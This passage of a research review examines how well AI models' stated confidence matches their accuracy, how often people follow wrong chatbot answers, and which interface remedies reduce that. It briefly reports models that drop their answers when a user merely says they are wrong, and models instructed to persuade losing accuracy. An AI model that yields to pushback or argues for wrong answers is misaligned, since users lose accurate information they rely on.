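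These models were also being used to win an argument, which is not how people normally use a chatbot. The drop in accuracy is a reason to be wary of systems trained or instructed to persuade, but it is weaker evidence about a chatbot asked for a recipe.

### Stated confidence

In the second Steyvers experiment, people trusted a model's answers most when they began "I am sure", less when they began "I am somewhat sure", and least when they began "I am not sure". Stated confidence would therefore be a useful cue if it matched accuracy, but whether it does varies a great deal between models and tasks.

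In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) tested six leading models on reading values off images of charts. Each model answered 102 questions and stated its confidence from 0 to 100.

| Model | Answers that were right | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable 5 | 97% | 89 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol | 97% | 98 |
| Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max | 96% | 90 |
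| Meta's Muse-Spark 1.2 | 95% | 94 |
| xAI's Grok-4.6 | 94% | 89 |
| Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro | 84% | 98 |

Four of the six models were more accurate than their stated confidence implied, but a user couldn't assume that the same confidence score meant the same accuracy in every model. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.1-Pro both had an average confidence of 98, yet Gemini was wrong about five times as often. Its mistakes were also mostly on the simpler questions, where a user would be least likely to look for them.

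Five of these models, with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 in place of Grok-4.6, also answered 41 questions from a folder of invented financial documents, a task closer to office work. They got 83% to 89% right when the folder held only relevant documents, and 68% to 81% when irrelevant ones were mixed in. Even with irrelevant documents, questions that needed two linked look-ups remained easy, but accuracy on those that needed five ranged from 38% to 71%. Sánchez, who works for the company Toryx, reports that stated confidence was much the same for right and wrong answers. The figures for five look-ups come from only seven questions, each asked three times, and an audit found that some of the study's conclusions depended on how the answers were graded. But the fall in accuracy between easy and hard questions is large.

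Confidence was furthest from accuracy on problems that nobody had solved. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of settling. After they removed unclear problems and ones already solved, 87 remained. The model's estimates implied that it would settle about 54 of them, but it settled 9. Its Brier score, a measure of error in probability estimates, was 0.35, worse than the 0.25 it would have received for answering 50% every time.

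Some of that gap probably comes from how the list was made. If a model picks problems because its estimates for them are high, many of those estimates will be too high. Mathematicians also misjudge open problems, and often spend years on ones they never solve.

The model still did better on the problems it was more confident about. It solved 4 of the 17 problems to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and 5 of the other 70. When each solved problem is paired with each unsolved one, the solved problem had the higher estimate in 71% of pairs. That figure is very uncertain because there were only nine successes, and a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of about 52% to 91%. If the pattern holds up, a mathematician could use the estimates to decide which problem to try first, without treating them as accurate probabilities.

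This is also the clearest case of a system that is both highly capable and badly calibrated. It proved or refuted nine open conjectures, which very few of its users could do. Someone who inferred from its assured manner that it was good at geometry would have been right, but would usually have been wrong to believe it about a particular conjecture. Khaitan and colleagues note that it repeatedly mistook a plausible first step for a full proof.

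Progress in calibration has been uneven. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found that larger models were better calibrated than smaller ones from the same generation, and that more reasoning generally improved calibration. But the worst-calibrated model it tested was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small model that is one of Google's newest. Its Brier score was 0.37, compared with 0.10 for the larger model in the same family (lower is better). On questions nobody could know the answer to, the best models were underconfident.

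A model's confidence may also fail to predict whether it will stand by an answer. In *Certainty robustness* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to state more confidence when it was right, but it very readily changed its answers when a user just told it that it was wrong.

All these studies asked the models to rate their confidence as a number. Most people never ask for one, so they have to judge an answer by its tone, which in the Steyvers experiments was a poor guide to whether it was right.

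### Answers about voting

Election rules are a good test of how much this matters, because they vary by state and change often, and a mistake about them can lose someone their vote. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions about each of ten US states in June 2026, and compared the answers with official sources. Of the answers in English, 71% were accurate and complete, 16% were accurate but left out something a voter might need, and 12% were outdated or wrong. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

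GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time, while Muse Spark did so 61% of the time. Across all six models, the rate was 71% in English and 55% in Spanish, and someone who reads only the Spanish answer can't see that the English one would more likely have been right. De la Fuente and colleagues also found no clear link between a model's citation habits and its accuracy. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, for example, did about equally well although they cited very different numbers and kinds of sources.

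These figures may overstate the errors voters saw. The researchers chose states where the rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and asked each question only once. They also used five of the six models through interfaces for software developers, which may lack the election safeguards in the public apps. Companies have also made changes since then. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) describes adding information from Democracy Works to ChatGPT, including registration deadlines, polling places and other requirements. Democracy Works compiles this information with election officials.

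Other tests gave quite different error rates. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) describes a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of answers about elections from four chatbots contained at least one factual error. Whether that is worse than 12% depends on how much each answer contains. A long answer can be quite likely to include a mistake even when almost all of its claims are accurate. For example, if every claim has a 98% chance of being right and an answer makes 20 independent claims, there is a 33% chance that at least one is wrong.

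Chatbots are better at rejecting deliberate falsehoods. In the voting test, no model endorsed misleading claims in English more than 4% of the time. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports an experiment with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, in which chatbots mostly rejected false stories spread by foreign states. The chatbots exposed users to fewer unchallenged falsehoods than ordinary search results did, but the AI summaries above those results did worse than the results themselves.

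A voter who asks a good chatbot how to register will probably get a better answer than a friend's guess. But if the answer includes a deadline, the voter should check it with the state or county election office, because they can't tell from the answer alone whether the date is wrong.

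## Which users follow wrong answers from AI most often?

People who score lower on reasoning tests probably follow wrong AI answers somewhat more often, but trust in AI seems to matter more. The most direct evidence comes from *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026), which reports three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at reasoning problems. Unlike most persuasion research, the experiments included a test of fluid intelligence.

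### Planting wrong answers

Each participant tried seven short problems that had a tempting wrong answer. In an invented problem of the same kind, a clamp and a bolt cost $110 together, and the clamp costs $100 more than the bolt. The bolt costs $5, but many people say $10, which would make the clamp $110 and the pair $120.

Most participants could consult a chatbot while they worked, and they were free to ignore or overrule it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way. It ran on GPT-4o, but the model's age matters little because the researchers controlled which answers were wrong.

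The first experiment tested 359 people in a laboratory. The 121 without a chatbot got 45.8% of the problems right. The others got 71.0% right when the chatbot's answer was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. These averages include the nearly half of problems on which people never opened the chat. When people did consult the chatbot, they followed its right answers 92.7% of the time and its wrong answers 79.8% of the time.

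Shaw and Nave call this cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI system's answer with minimal scrutiny. They distinguish it from cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep thinking, as they might with a calculator. In their theory, AI is a third system of thought alongside the fast intuition and slow deliberation that psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous, but their results don't depend on that theory. They didn't observe scrutiny directly, so they counted someone who studied the chatbot's explanation and found it convincing the same as someone who copied the answer without reading further.

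People with the chatbot were also more confident, averaging 77.0 out of 100, 11.7 points higher than people without it. Their accuracy rose by only about half as much, because half the chatbot's answers were wrong. Confidence therefore exceeded accuracy by about 26 points with the chatbot and 20 points without it. People who happened to receive more wrong answers were not significantly less confident. *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, by Fernandes and colleagues (cited in *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, 2026), also describes a disconnect between how well people perform and how well they judge their performance.

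In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants were limited to 30 seconds per problem. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one problem, which served as a baseline. The time limit reduced unaided accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the same limit, people who used the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% right when its answers were accurate and 12.1% right when they were faulty.

The third experiment, with 450 people online, tested whether rewards and feedback would make people more careful. Some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer, and learned after each problem whether they had been right. They overruled wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for everyone else. They also overruled right advice less often (about 8% of the time, compared with 12%), so they weren't simply rejecting more advice overall. The chatbot's errors were random,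 so seeing one didn't help people predict the next. The improvement probably came from people checking the problems themselves.

Wrong answers from the chatbot still lowered accuracy a lot. People with rewards and feedback got 64.2% right without the chatbot and 45.5% right when it was wrong, a drop of about 19 points. The others dropped about 12 points, from 42.4% to 30.7%. The difference between those two drops could easily be chance, but there is no sign that rewards and feedback reduced the harm from wrong answers.

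### When following the AI pays

Following wrong answers is a bad result only if people could have done better some other way. In the first experiment, if p is the share of the chatbot's answers that are right and people behave as they did there, then

accuracy with the chatbot = p × 71.0% + (1 − p) × 31.5%

With half the answers right, that comes to 51.25%, which is above the 45.8% that people managed alone. So users gained on average from a chatbot that was wrong half the time, even though they followed most of the wrong answers they saw. The two options break even when

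p = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 0.36

If users' behaviour stayed fixed, access to the chatbot would therefore improve their accuracy once the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time. People who are right 45.8% of the time could gain from a less accurate source by using it selectively, for example by consulting it mainly on problems they couldn't solve, or by rejecting more of its wrong answers than its right ones. Chance may also explain part of the gap between 36% and 45.8%.

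The same comparison is possible in the other two experiments:

| Experiment and condition | Right without AI | Right with AI that was wrong half the time |
|---|---|---|
| First | 45.8% | 51.3% |
| Second, no time limit | 46.9% | 51.9% |
| Second, 30 seconds per problem | 32.6% | 38.9% |
| Third, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 49.6% |
| Third, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 63.3% |

The last row is the exception, because people did well enough alone that a chatbot wrong half the time didn't help. By the same calculation, it would have had to be right about 53% of the time to help them.

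The better people are at a task, the more accurate an AI system has to be before they should defer to it. Suppose one person solves 20% of problems alone, another solves 80%, and an AI system gets 60% right. If neither person can tell which of its answers are wrong, the first should copy every answer and the second should copy none. The first person would triple their score, but they would also follow 100% of the wrong answers, which is the worst possible result in an experiment that measures only how often people do that.

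Rejecting good advice can be just as costly. An engineer who is right 80% of the time and never yields to an AI system that is right 90% of the time makes twice as many mistakes as someone who copies everything it says. Participants in the second experiment who consulted the chatbot failed to follow its right answers about 20% of the time without a time limit and 33% with one. (Some of the people with 30 seconds may just have run out of time.)

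The formula predicts that with a chatbot that is 90% accurate, users would get only 67% of problems right, because in the experiment they consulted the chatbot on only about half of them. They would make far more errors by not using it than by believing its mistakes. This prediction is rough, because people might consult such an accurate chatbot more often.

### Intelligence, effort and trust

Shaw and Nave gave participants a two-minute, 13-question test of fluid intelligence and short questionnaires on need for cognition (how much people enjoy effortful thinking) and trust in AI. The table shows how the odds of each outcome change when someone scores one standard deviation higher on a trait. A figure below 1 means that higher scorers followed or depended on the AI less.

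| Trait | Following wrong advice, first experiment | Following any advice, second experiment | Surrender, all experiments | Dependence of accuracy on the AI, all experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid intelligence | 0.23 | 1.09 (not significant) | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Need for cognition | 0.74 (not significant) | 0.84 (not significant) | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Trust in AI | 3.47 | 2.51 | 4.36 | 2.81 |

The first figure suggests a very large difference by intelligence. If a typical user follows wrong advice 80% of the time, an odds ratio of 0.23 implies that someone one standard deviation more intelligent follows it about 48% of the time. The 95% interval is 0.12 to 0.44, so chance isn't a plausible explanation.

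In the second experiment, intelligence had no detectable effect on whether people followed advice. But that analysis combined right and wrong advice. If more intelligent people accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones, the two effects could cancel out, so the result doesn't contradict the first experiment.

A bigger problem is that the chatbot's wrong answer was also the mistake people were most likely to make on their own. Someone who already thought the bolt cost $10 when the chatbot said "$10" would count as following wrong advice, although the chatbot hadn't changed their answer. Suppose one person gives the tempting wrong answer on 30% of problems and another on 70%, and both ignore the chatbot. They would still appear to follow its wrong advice 30% and 70% of the time, an odds ratio of 0.18. One standard deviation of intelligence is unlikely to make that much difference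 to unaided performance, so this could explain a good part of the effect but probably not all of it.

The odds ratio of 0.37 for surrender has the same weakness. It comes from problems where people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong. They followed it on 73.2% of these, overruled it and found the right answer on 19.7%, and overruled it but still got the problem wrong on 7.1%. The ratio compares following the chatbot with overruling it and finding the right answer. A person therefore counts as not surrendering only if they solve the problem, and more able people are better at that with or without a chatbot.

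The last column of the table is more informative because it compares people's accuracy when the AI was right with their accuracy when it was wrong. Suppose a person copies the AI on a share c of problems and reasons alone on the rest, where they are right a share a of the time. Then

accuracy with right advice = c + (1 − c) × a

accuracy with wrong advice = (1 − c) × a

The gap between the two is c, however able the person is. People who ignored the AI completely would have no gap.

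Shaw and Nave measured this gap in odds, where it depends slightly more on ability than it does in percentage points. For an average person, the odds of a right answer were about 16 times as high with right advice as with wrong advice. The published figures imply that this ratio falls to about 11 for someone one standard deviation above average in intelligence and rises to about 23 for someone one standard deviation below. The ratio varies much more with trust in AI, from about 6 for someone one standard deviation less trusting than average to about 45 for someone one standard deviation more trusting.

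Intelligence does seem to offer some protection, but even the more able participants' performance depended heavily on whether the AI was right. Differences in effort could also explain part of the apparent protection. People who want to finish quickly may copy the chatbot and also rush through the intelligence test, which would link low scores to copying even if reasoning ability made no difference. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that people with little motivation can look overreliant just because they barely engage with the task. The result for trust is also hard to interpret, because people filled in that questionnaire after working with the chatbot, and some may have reported trusting AI because they had just relied on it.

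Intelligence and need for cognition (how much someone enjoys hard thinking) may matter at different stages. In the first experiment, people with a higher need for cognition consulted the chatbot less, but once they had consulted it, they were not significantly less likely to follow its wrong answers. More intelligent people consulted it about as often as others, or perhaps slightly less, but were more likely to reject its wrong answers. The second experiment found a similar pattern in who consulted the chatbot. People who used it at least twice scored lower on need for cognition than people who rarely used it, but had almost the same average intelligence score (6.12 and 6.16 out of 13). The published test of the difference in need for cognition overstates the certainty because it treats each problem as if it came from a different person, but the difference would probably still be significant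 if this were corrected.

These results support claim A (less able people are easier to influence in general) more than claim B (apparent intelligence persuades them especially). The chatbot had the same confident manner for everyone, so the experiments can't show whether lower scorers responded to how intelligent it seemed. They might have accepted the same answers from a hesitant chatbot or an anonymous note.

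### When people could say "I don't know"

The Shaw and Nave experiments recorded whether people were right or wrong, but not whether they would have preferred to give no answer. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) let people decline to answer. Across five experiments, they asked 3,132 people about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that their AI system almost always got wrong.

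In the first two experiments, people without AI declined to answer 36% and 44% of the questions, while people who could consult the AI declined 6% and 3%. In a third experiment, which also measured confidence, access to the AI reduced the share of right answers from 28% to 10% among people with no money at stake and raised their average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100. In the fifth experiment, the AI's answer appeared whether or not people asked for it, and the share of questions declined by people with no money at stake fell from 35% to 1%.

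Marcoccia and colleagues don't report how this varied with intelligence, but an effect this large leaves little room for variation. Even if only the most able fifth of people had ever declined to answer in that last case, they would have declined only about 5% of questions.

Reasoning ability may also protect people only when they can check an answer by reasoning. People can reject a wrong answer about the bolt by seeing that $10 and $110 add up to $120, but they can't work out the colour of a turtle in a film they haven't seen. The link with intelligence in the Shaw and Nave experiments may therefore be weaker for factual questions, such as the date of a voter registration deadline.

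Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who followed the advice were not sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants had no way of knowing that. Someone who has found chatbots right about most things has a good reason to believe one about a film, and some leading models did often get all but the hardest of these questions right. The loss of doubt is harder to defend, because people who would otherwise have admitted that they didn't know became quite confident of an answer they couldn't check.

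### Expertise and the enjoyment of thinking

People with a higher need for cognition were also somewhat less likely to follow an AI system that argued for a wrong answer. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments in which people answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts. Each person then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 instructed to argue for a particular answer, right or wrong.

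Across the first three experiments, someone one standard deviation higher in need for cognition was about 4 percentage points less likely to adopt the adviser's answer. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) cites an earlier finding that fits this, that people low in need for cognition are more likely to rely on AI too much. But 4 points is a small effect given that the AI advisers persuaded people in about 70% of disagreements. Need for cognition was also one of ten parts of a questionnaire that the researchers examined, and the effect's p-value was .054 after they corrected for the number of tests. A related measure, how far people's confidence moved towards the adviser's answer, gave clearer results.

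People who rated themselves as more expert in physics, logic or probability were no harder to persuade. They were more accurate at the start, so the ratings reflected some real knowledge. But most participants in these three experiments were students at one American university, and only 3% of all the ratings were "advanced", so the result is weak evidence about how physicists would respond. Real expertise could still help, because novices have less basis for evaluating a fluent or technical answer, as Liu and colleagues note.

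People who started with the right answer were harder to mislead when they were confident in it. The researchers' model predicts that an AI adviser arguing for the wrong answer would persuade them 82% of the time if they were 50% confident, and 60% of the time if they were 90% confident. But people can't rely on feeling sure, because 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Confidence can also stop people who are wrong from accepting a correction, although in these data it had less effect on them than on people who started out right.

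Without feedback on their answers, people didn't learn to distrust an AI that was always wrong. After four conversations in the third experiment, an AI that had been wrong every time changed people's minds in 48% of cases, compared with 38% for one that had been right every time, though the difference could be due to chance. Jones and colleagues didn't test participants' intelligence, so it's not clear whether more intelligent people would have done better.

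Their fourth experiment came closer to testing claim B, because it compared AI advisers with human ones. People agreed with the AI advisers 83% of the time and with the human advisers 65% of the time, and they rated the AI as more reliable. But the researchers dropped the questionnaire that included need for cognition, so the experiment can't show whether the AI's advantage was larger for some people than for others. The AI also wrote much longer messages and used far more mathematics, so people may have been responding to better arguments rather than to an impression of intelligence.

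### Knowing how AI works

People who know less about AI tend to be keener to use it. *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025) reports seven studies of this, most of which tested knowledge of AI with multiple-choice questions. In one, students with lower scores were more willing to have a chatbot write their assignments. In another, people with lower scores reported using AI tools more often over the previous six months. The same pattern appeared across 27 countries, though a comparison of countries is weak evidence about individuals.

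Most people expected the opposite. In four surveys, 64% to 74% of people predicted that those who knew more about AI would want to use it more. All 36 executives questioned at a European insurance company said they would aim AI products at customers who knew more about AI.

The link is modest. Published statistics from the four studies that used simple measures of individuals' interest or past use imply correlations between about −0.07 and −0.32. General knowledge doesn't fully explain the link, because the result in the study of past use hardly changed after controlling for scores on a quiz about history, biology, geography and literature. But that quiz is closer to a measure of crystallized than of fluid intelligence, so reasoning ability could still play a part.

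Tully and colleagues think this happens because AI seems more magical to people who don't understand how it works. People with lower scores felt more awe at AI and found it more magical, although they also thought it less capable and feared it more. If that is right, they may have been keen on AI because of something close to apparent intelligence, rather than because they had concluded it was accurate. That would be the closest the AI research comes to supporting claim B. But the studies measured knowledge of AI rather than reasoning ability, and willingness to use AI rather than willingness to believe it.

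The last study also found that the link depends on the task. People who knew less about AI were more willing to let it do tasks that seem to need distinctly human qualities, such as emotion or a sense of humour. People who knew more were more willing to let it do other tasks.

Careless answering could explain some of this. People who click at random do badly on a knowledge test and score near the middle of any preference scale. They would therefore seem unusually keen on AI where most people strongly prefer a human, and reluctant where most prefer AI. In the study of student assignments, 42% of participants failed an attention check, but the link remained significant without them, so carelessness is unlikely to explain all of it.

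The reversal matters for the reasoning problems in the Shaw and Nave experiments. Tully and colleagues count logic and computation among the abilities that don't seem distinctly human, so their results suggest that people who know more about AI would be more willing to use a chatbot on a problem about the price of a bolt. These studies didn't test whether those people would also be better at noticing that the chatbot's answer was wrong.

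## What reduces reliance on wrong AI answers, and for whom?

Many remedies make people follow fewer wrong answers from AI, but most of them probably also make people follow fewer right ones. Links to sources are the most promising exception so far. There is very little evidence on whether any remedy works better for people with stronger or weaker reasoning.

### What a good remedy would do

Researchers call the goal appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies that measured it. The remedy helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. They also warn against using trust ratings as a substitute for measuring reliance, because someone can trust an accurate system and copy everything it says without being able to spot its mistakes.

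A remedy can greatly reduce overreliance without improving anyone's results. Suppose someone who would get half of 100 questions right alone answers them with an AI system's help. The figures below are invented.

| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Score if the AI is right half the time | Score if the AI is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 90% | 80% | 52.5 | 78 |
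| Warning that makes users distrust everything | 60% | 50% | 52.5 | 69 |
| Remedy that helps users spot errors | 90% | 50% | 60 | 81 |

The warning reduces how often users follow wrong advice by 30 points, as much as the better remedy does. But the user's score stays the same with the weaker AI system and falls by 9 points with the stronger one. Experiments usually include many planted wrong answers, so a blanket warning will tend to look better there than it would in ordinary use.

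If p is the share of the AI's answers that are right and a is the share of questions the user would get right alone, a warning raises the score only when

(fall in wrong advice followed) / (fall in right advice followed) > [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − a) / a]

With an AI system that is right 80% of the time, the right-hand side is 1 for a user who would get 80% right alone, 4 for one who would get 50% and 16 for one who would get 20%. The same warning can therefore help a skilled user and harm an unskilled one. (The formula assumes that people do equally well alone on the questions the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong.)

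In Shaw and Nave's experiments, the chatbot's wrong answer was often the mistake people would have made anyway, which makes it hard to measure how much they relied on the chatbot. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, avoid this problem by having people answer before and after they see the advice, and counting only the cases where the first answer differed from it. They then divide the share of right advice that people followed by the share of wrong advice they followed, so a ratio of 1 means that people can't tell the two apart.

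That ratio can still mislead. Someone who follows 10% of right advice and 5% of wrong advice has a ratio of 2, while someone who follows 90% and 60% has a ratio of 1.5. If both would get half the questions right on their own and the AI is right 80% of the time, the first person gets about 54 out of 100 questions right and the second gets 80.

### Making people think first

A cognitive forcing step is a part of an interface that makes people think before they can accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists do a similar job. In the best-known test with AI, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), 199 people saw pictures of meals. They had to find the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and replace it with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar.

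A simulated AI system identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to make their own choice first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion.

When the AI picked the wrong ingredient, people followed it 64% of the time with the plain explanations and 48% with the forcing steps. They found the right ingredient 8% of the time with plain explanations and 27% with forcing steps. The forcing steps helped, but people with no AI found the right ingredient 49% of the time.

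Across all the questions, people found the right ingredient 56% of the time with plain explanations and 57% with forcing steps, which is no detectable difference. Judging from the averages, accuracy fell from roughly 72% to 67% on the questions where the AI was right, which cancelled most of the gain on the questions where it was wrong. The three forcing steps also didn't differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than waiting.

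To see who benefited, Buçinca and colleagues also split people at the median on need for cognition. The table covers only questions where the AI was wrong about the ingredient.

| Need for cognition | Followed the AI, plain explanation | Followed the AI, forcing step | Found the right ingredient, plain explanation | Found the right ingredient, forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 77% | 57% | 8% | 29% |
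| Low | 50% | 37% | 9% | 26% |

They conclude that the steps mostly helped people who enjoy hard thinking, and might therefore widen the gap between users. The evidence for this is weak. Reliance on wrong advice fell by 20 points in the high group and 13 in the low group, and only the drop in the high group was statistically significant. But the published statistics imply that the 7-point difference between the drops has a standard error of about 11 points, so a difference at least that large would appear about half the time even if the steps helped both groups equally. An experiment of this kind would need roughly 3,600 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 7 points.

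Both groups got significantly better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. The high group gained more on the full task (9 points, compared with 3 or 4), which also required finding the best replacement, but chance could explain that difference too.

More surprisingly, the table shows that people low in need for cognition followed the AI's wrong suggestion about the ingredient less often than people high in it did. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* cites this same experiment for the claim that people low in need for cognition rely on AI too much. They still didn't do better, because they more often chose some other wrong ingredient. Perhaps they paid less attention to everything, including the AI.

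Forcing steps are also unpopular. When the AI was wrong, people did best with the designs they liked and trusted least. If a company lets users turn such a step off, many probably will.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) later tested cognitive forcing steps on longer AI output in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. In the study, 214 people reviewed an AI system's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews. Three of the plans contained a planted error, such as a missing step. Before giving a final verdict, some people had to identify an assumption behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if its most important step changed or failed, and some had to do both. A control group just clicked "Proceed".

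The people asked about assumptions missed the fewest errors, and those asked "what if" missed the most. These two groups differed significantly from each other, but neither differed significantly from the control group. So one question may be better than the other, but it isn't clear that either is better than no question.

A regression in the same paper seems to contradict this, because it shows lower accuracy in the assumptions group than in the control group. But it also reverses the difference between tasks with and without errors, which suggests that right and wrong judgments may have been swapped in the coding. If so, the case for asking about assumptions is stronger than the simple comparison implies. Ghosh and colleagues also measured need for cognition, but used it as a control and didn't test whether the questions helped some people more than others.

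### Explanations and sources

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) predicted that an explanation would help people catch mistakes only when it makes an answer much easier to check. Anyone can check an answer to the bolt problem by adding two prices, but a page about the chemistry of corrosion gives most readers more to read without making mistakes easier to find.

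Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested explanations and sources with 308 people. Each person answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. The questions were so hard that people in a pilot study did worse than they would have by guessing. A fictional AI system called Theta answered half of the questions correctly. Its answers came with an explanation, clickable sources, both or neither.

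Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Sources increased agreement when Theta was right, though by less than explanations did, and reduced it when Theta was wrong. Sources thus produced the pattern in the last row of the invented table, which few other remedies have done.

Sources may work because they give people another place to check the answer. In a preliminary study with 16 people, one question involved putting a grain of rice on the first square of a Go board and doubling the number of grains on each square after that. ChatGPT assumed the wrong board size. A participant who knew relatively little about language models accepted the answer, then found the error by checking the sources. But sources can only help in this way if people open the links, and Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which participants rarely did. Answers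 with sources also made people more confident.

People also followed fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one ChatGPT answer in the preliminary study had Paris hosting the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo, but also had each city hosting twice. A reader can notice that without knowing anything about the Olympics. But only three explanations in the main experiment contained a contradiction, so this result needs repeating with more examples.

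Experience may help people resist wrong advice, but perhaps less when the advice comes with reasons. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with online workers on decisions about tutoring. When the AI gave only a wrong label, the tutors were wrong 66% of the time and the online workers 76%. When it gave written reasoning, the two groups didn't differ significantly. A plausible argument may cancel out some of the benefit of experience, but the contrast between the two conditions could also be chance.

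### Expressing doubt

An AI system can also warn users that a particular answer may be wrong. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and colleagues, people looked up medical information with an AI search engine. According to *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), the researchers paired wrong answers with either first-person doubt (along the lines of "I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but..."). *Is That Clear?* (2026), which cites the experiment, reports that first-person doubt can make people rely less on the answers.

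Like any statement of confidence, an expression of uncertainty helps only if it matches the model's accuracy, and Liu and colleagues identify poor calibration as the approach's main weakness. If a model adds "I'm not sure" to answers more or less at random, the phrase has the same effect as the blanket warning in the invented table. Buçinca and colleagues also tried showing the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was unsure, and found no significant difference from the plain explanation.

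Bo and colleagues compared three remedies. Their 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. Everyone received advice from GPT-4o that the researchers had arranged to be either good or bad. One group also saw a reminder to verify the information, another saw red highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability, and a third received advice that led up to an answer without stating it. The table shows how often people whose first answer to a logic question differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer.

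| Advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With the answer left unstated | 58% | 37% |

Highlighting and leaving answers unstated both significantly reduced how often people followed wrong advice. They also seem to have reduced how often people followed right advice, though those drops could be due to chance. The reminder looks best, and was the only remedy to significantly improve the ratio of right to wrong advice followed (p = .04).

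That isn't strong evidence for reminders, because it was the only significant result among a dozen comparisons of that ratio across the two tasks, and it comes from just two logic questions. None of the remedies improved the ratio in the jar task. Bo and colleagues also expect people to stop noticing a reminder that appears under every answer.

Final accuracy on the logic questions didn't differ significantly between the groups either. Overall, people were right 36% of the time before the advice and 46% after it. They would have reached 62% if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and the AI's.

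In the jar experiment, people who had to do the last calculation themselves moved towards bad advice 57% of the time, compared with 85% for those who received plain advice. But they also moved towards good advice less often, 67% compared with 91%. Many seem to have ignored the advice because using it was too much work.

Highlighting has a different problem. It reflects the probability of a word, not the probability that a claim is true. A model may give "rusted" a low probability only because "corroded" would fit the sentence equally well, so red highlighting on that word doesn't indicate whether the cable is rusted.

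### Declining to answer

A system that gives no answer when it is likely to be wrong spares users from having to spot the error. Researchers call this abstention. How much it helps depends on what the user can do without the answer.

Suppose an AI system would get 80 of 100 questions right, but withholds 20 answers, 12 of which would have been wrong. The answers it still gives are 90% accurate. Suppose also that users follow 90% of right advice and 80% of wrong advice. Withholding those answers raises the score of someone who would get 80% right alone from about 82 to 88, but lowers the score of someone who would get 20% right alone from about 74 to 71, because they lose eight right answers from the AI and can rarely replace them.

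That calculation treats a missing answer as no better than a wrong one, though it is often much better. A voter who gets no answer about a registration deadline can call the county office, but one who gets the wrong date may not find out until it's too late.

*The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) studied how people react to an AI that sometimes gives no advice. In the experiment, 455 people made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Some received AI advice on every decision, while the rest saw "No advice available" on two of the first six. The researchers then measured how often people switched to the AI's recommendation on the last two decisions.

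| Self-rated financial skill | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Top quarter | 38% | 53% |
| Everyone else | 73% | 68% |

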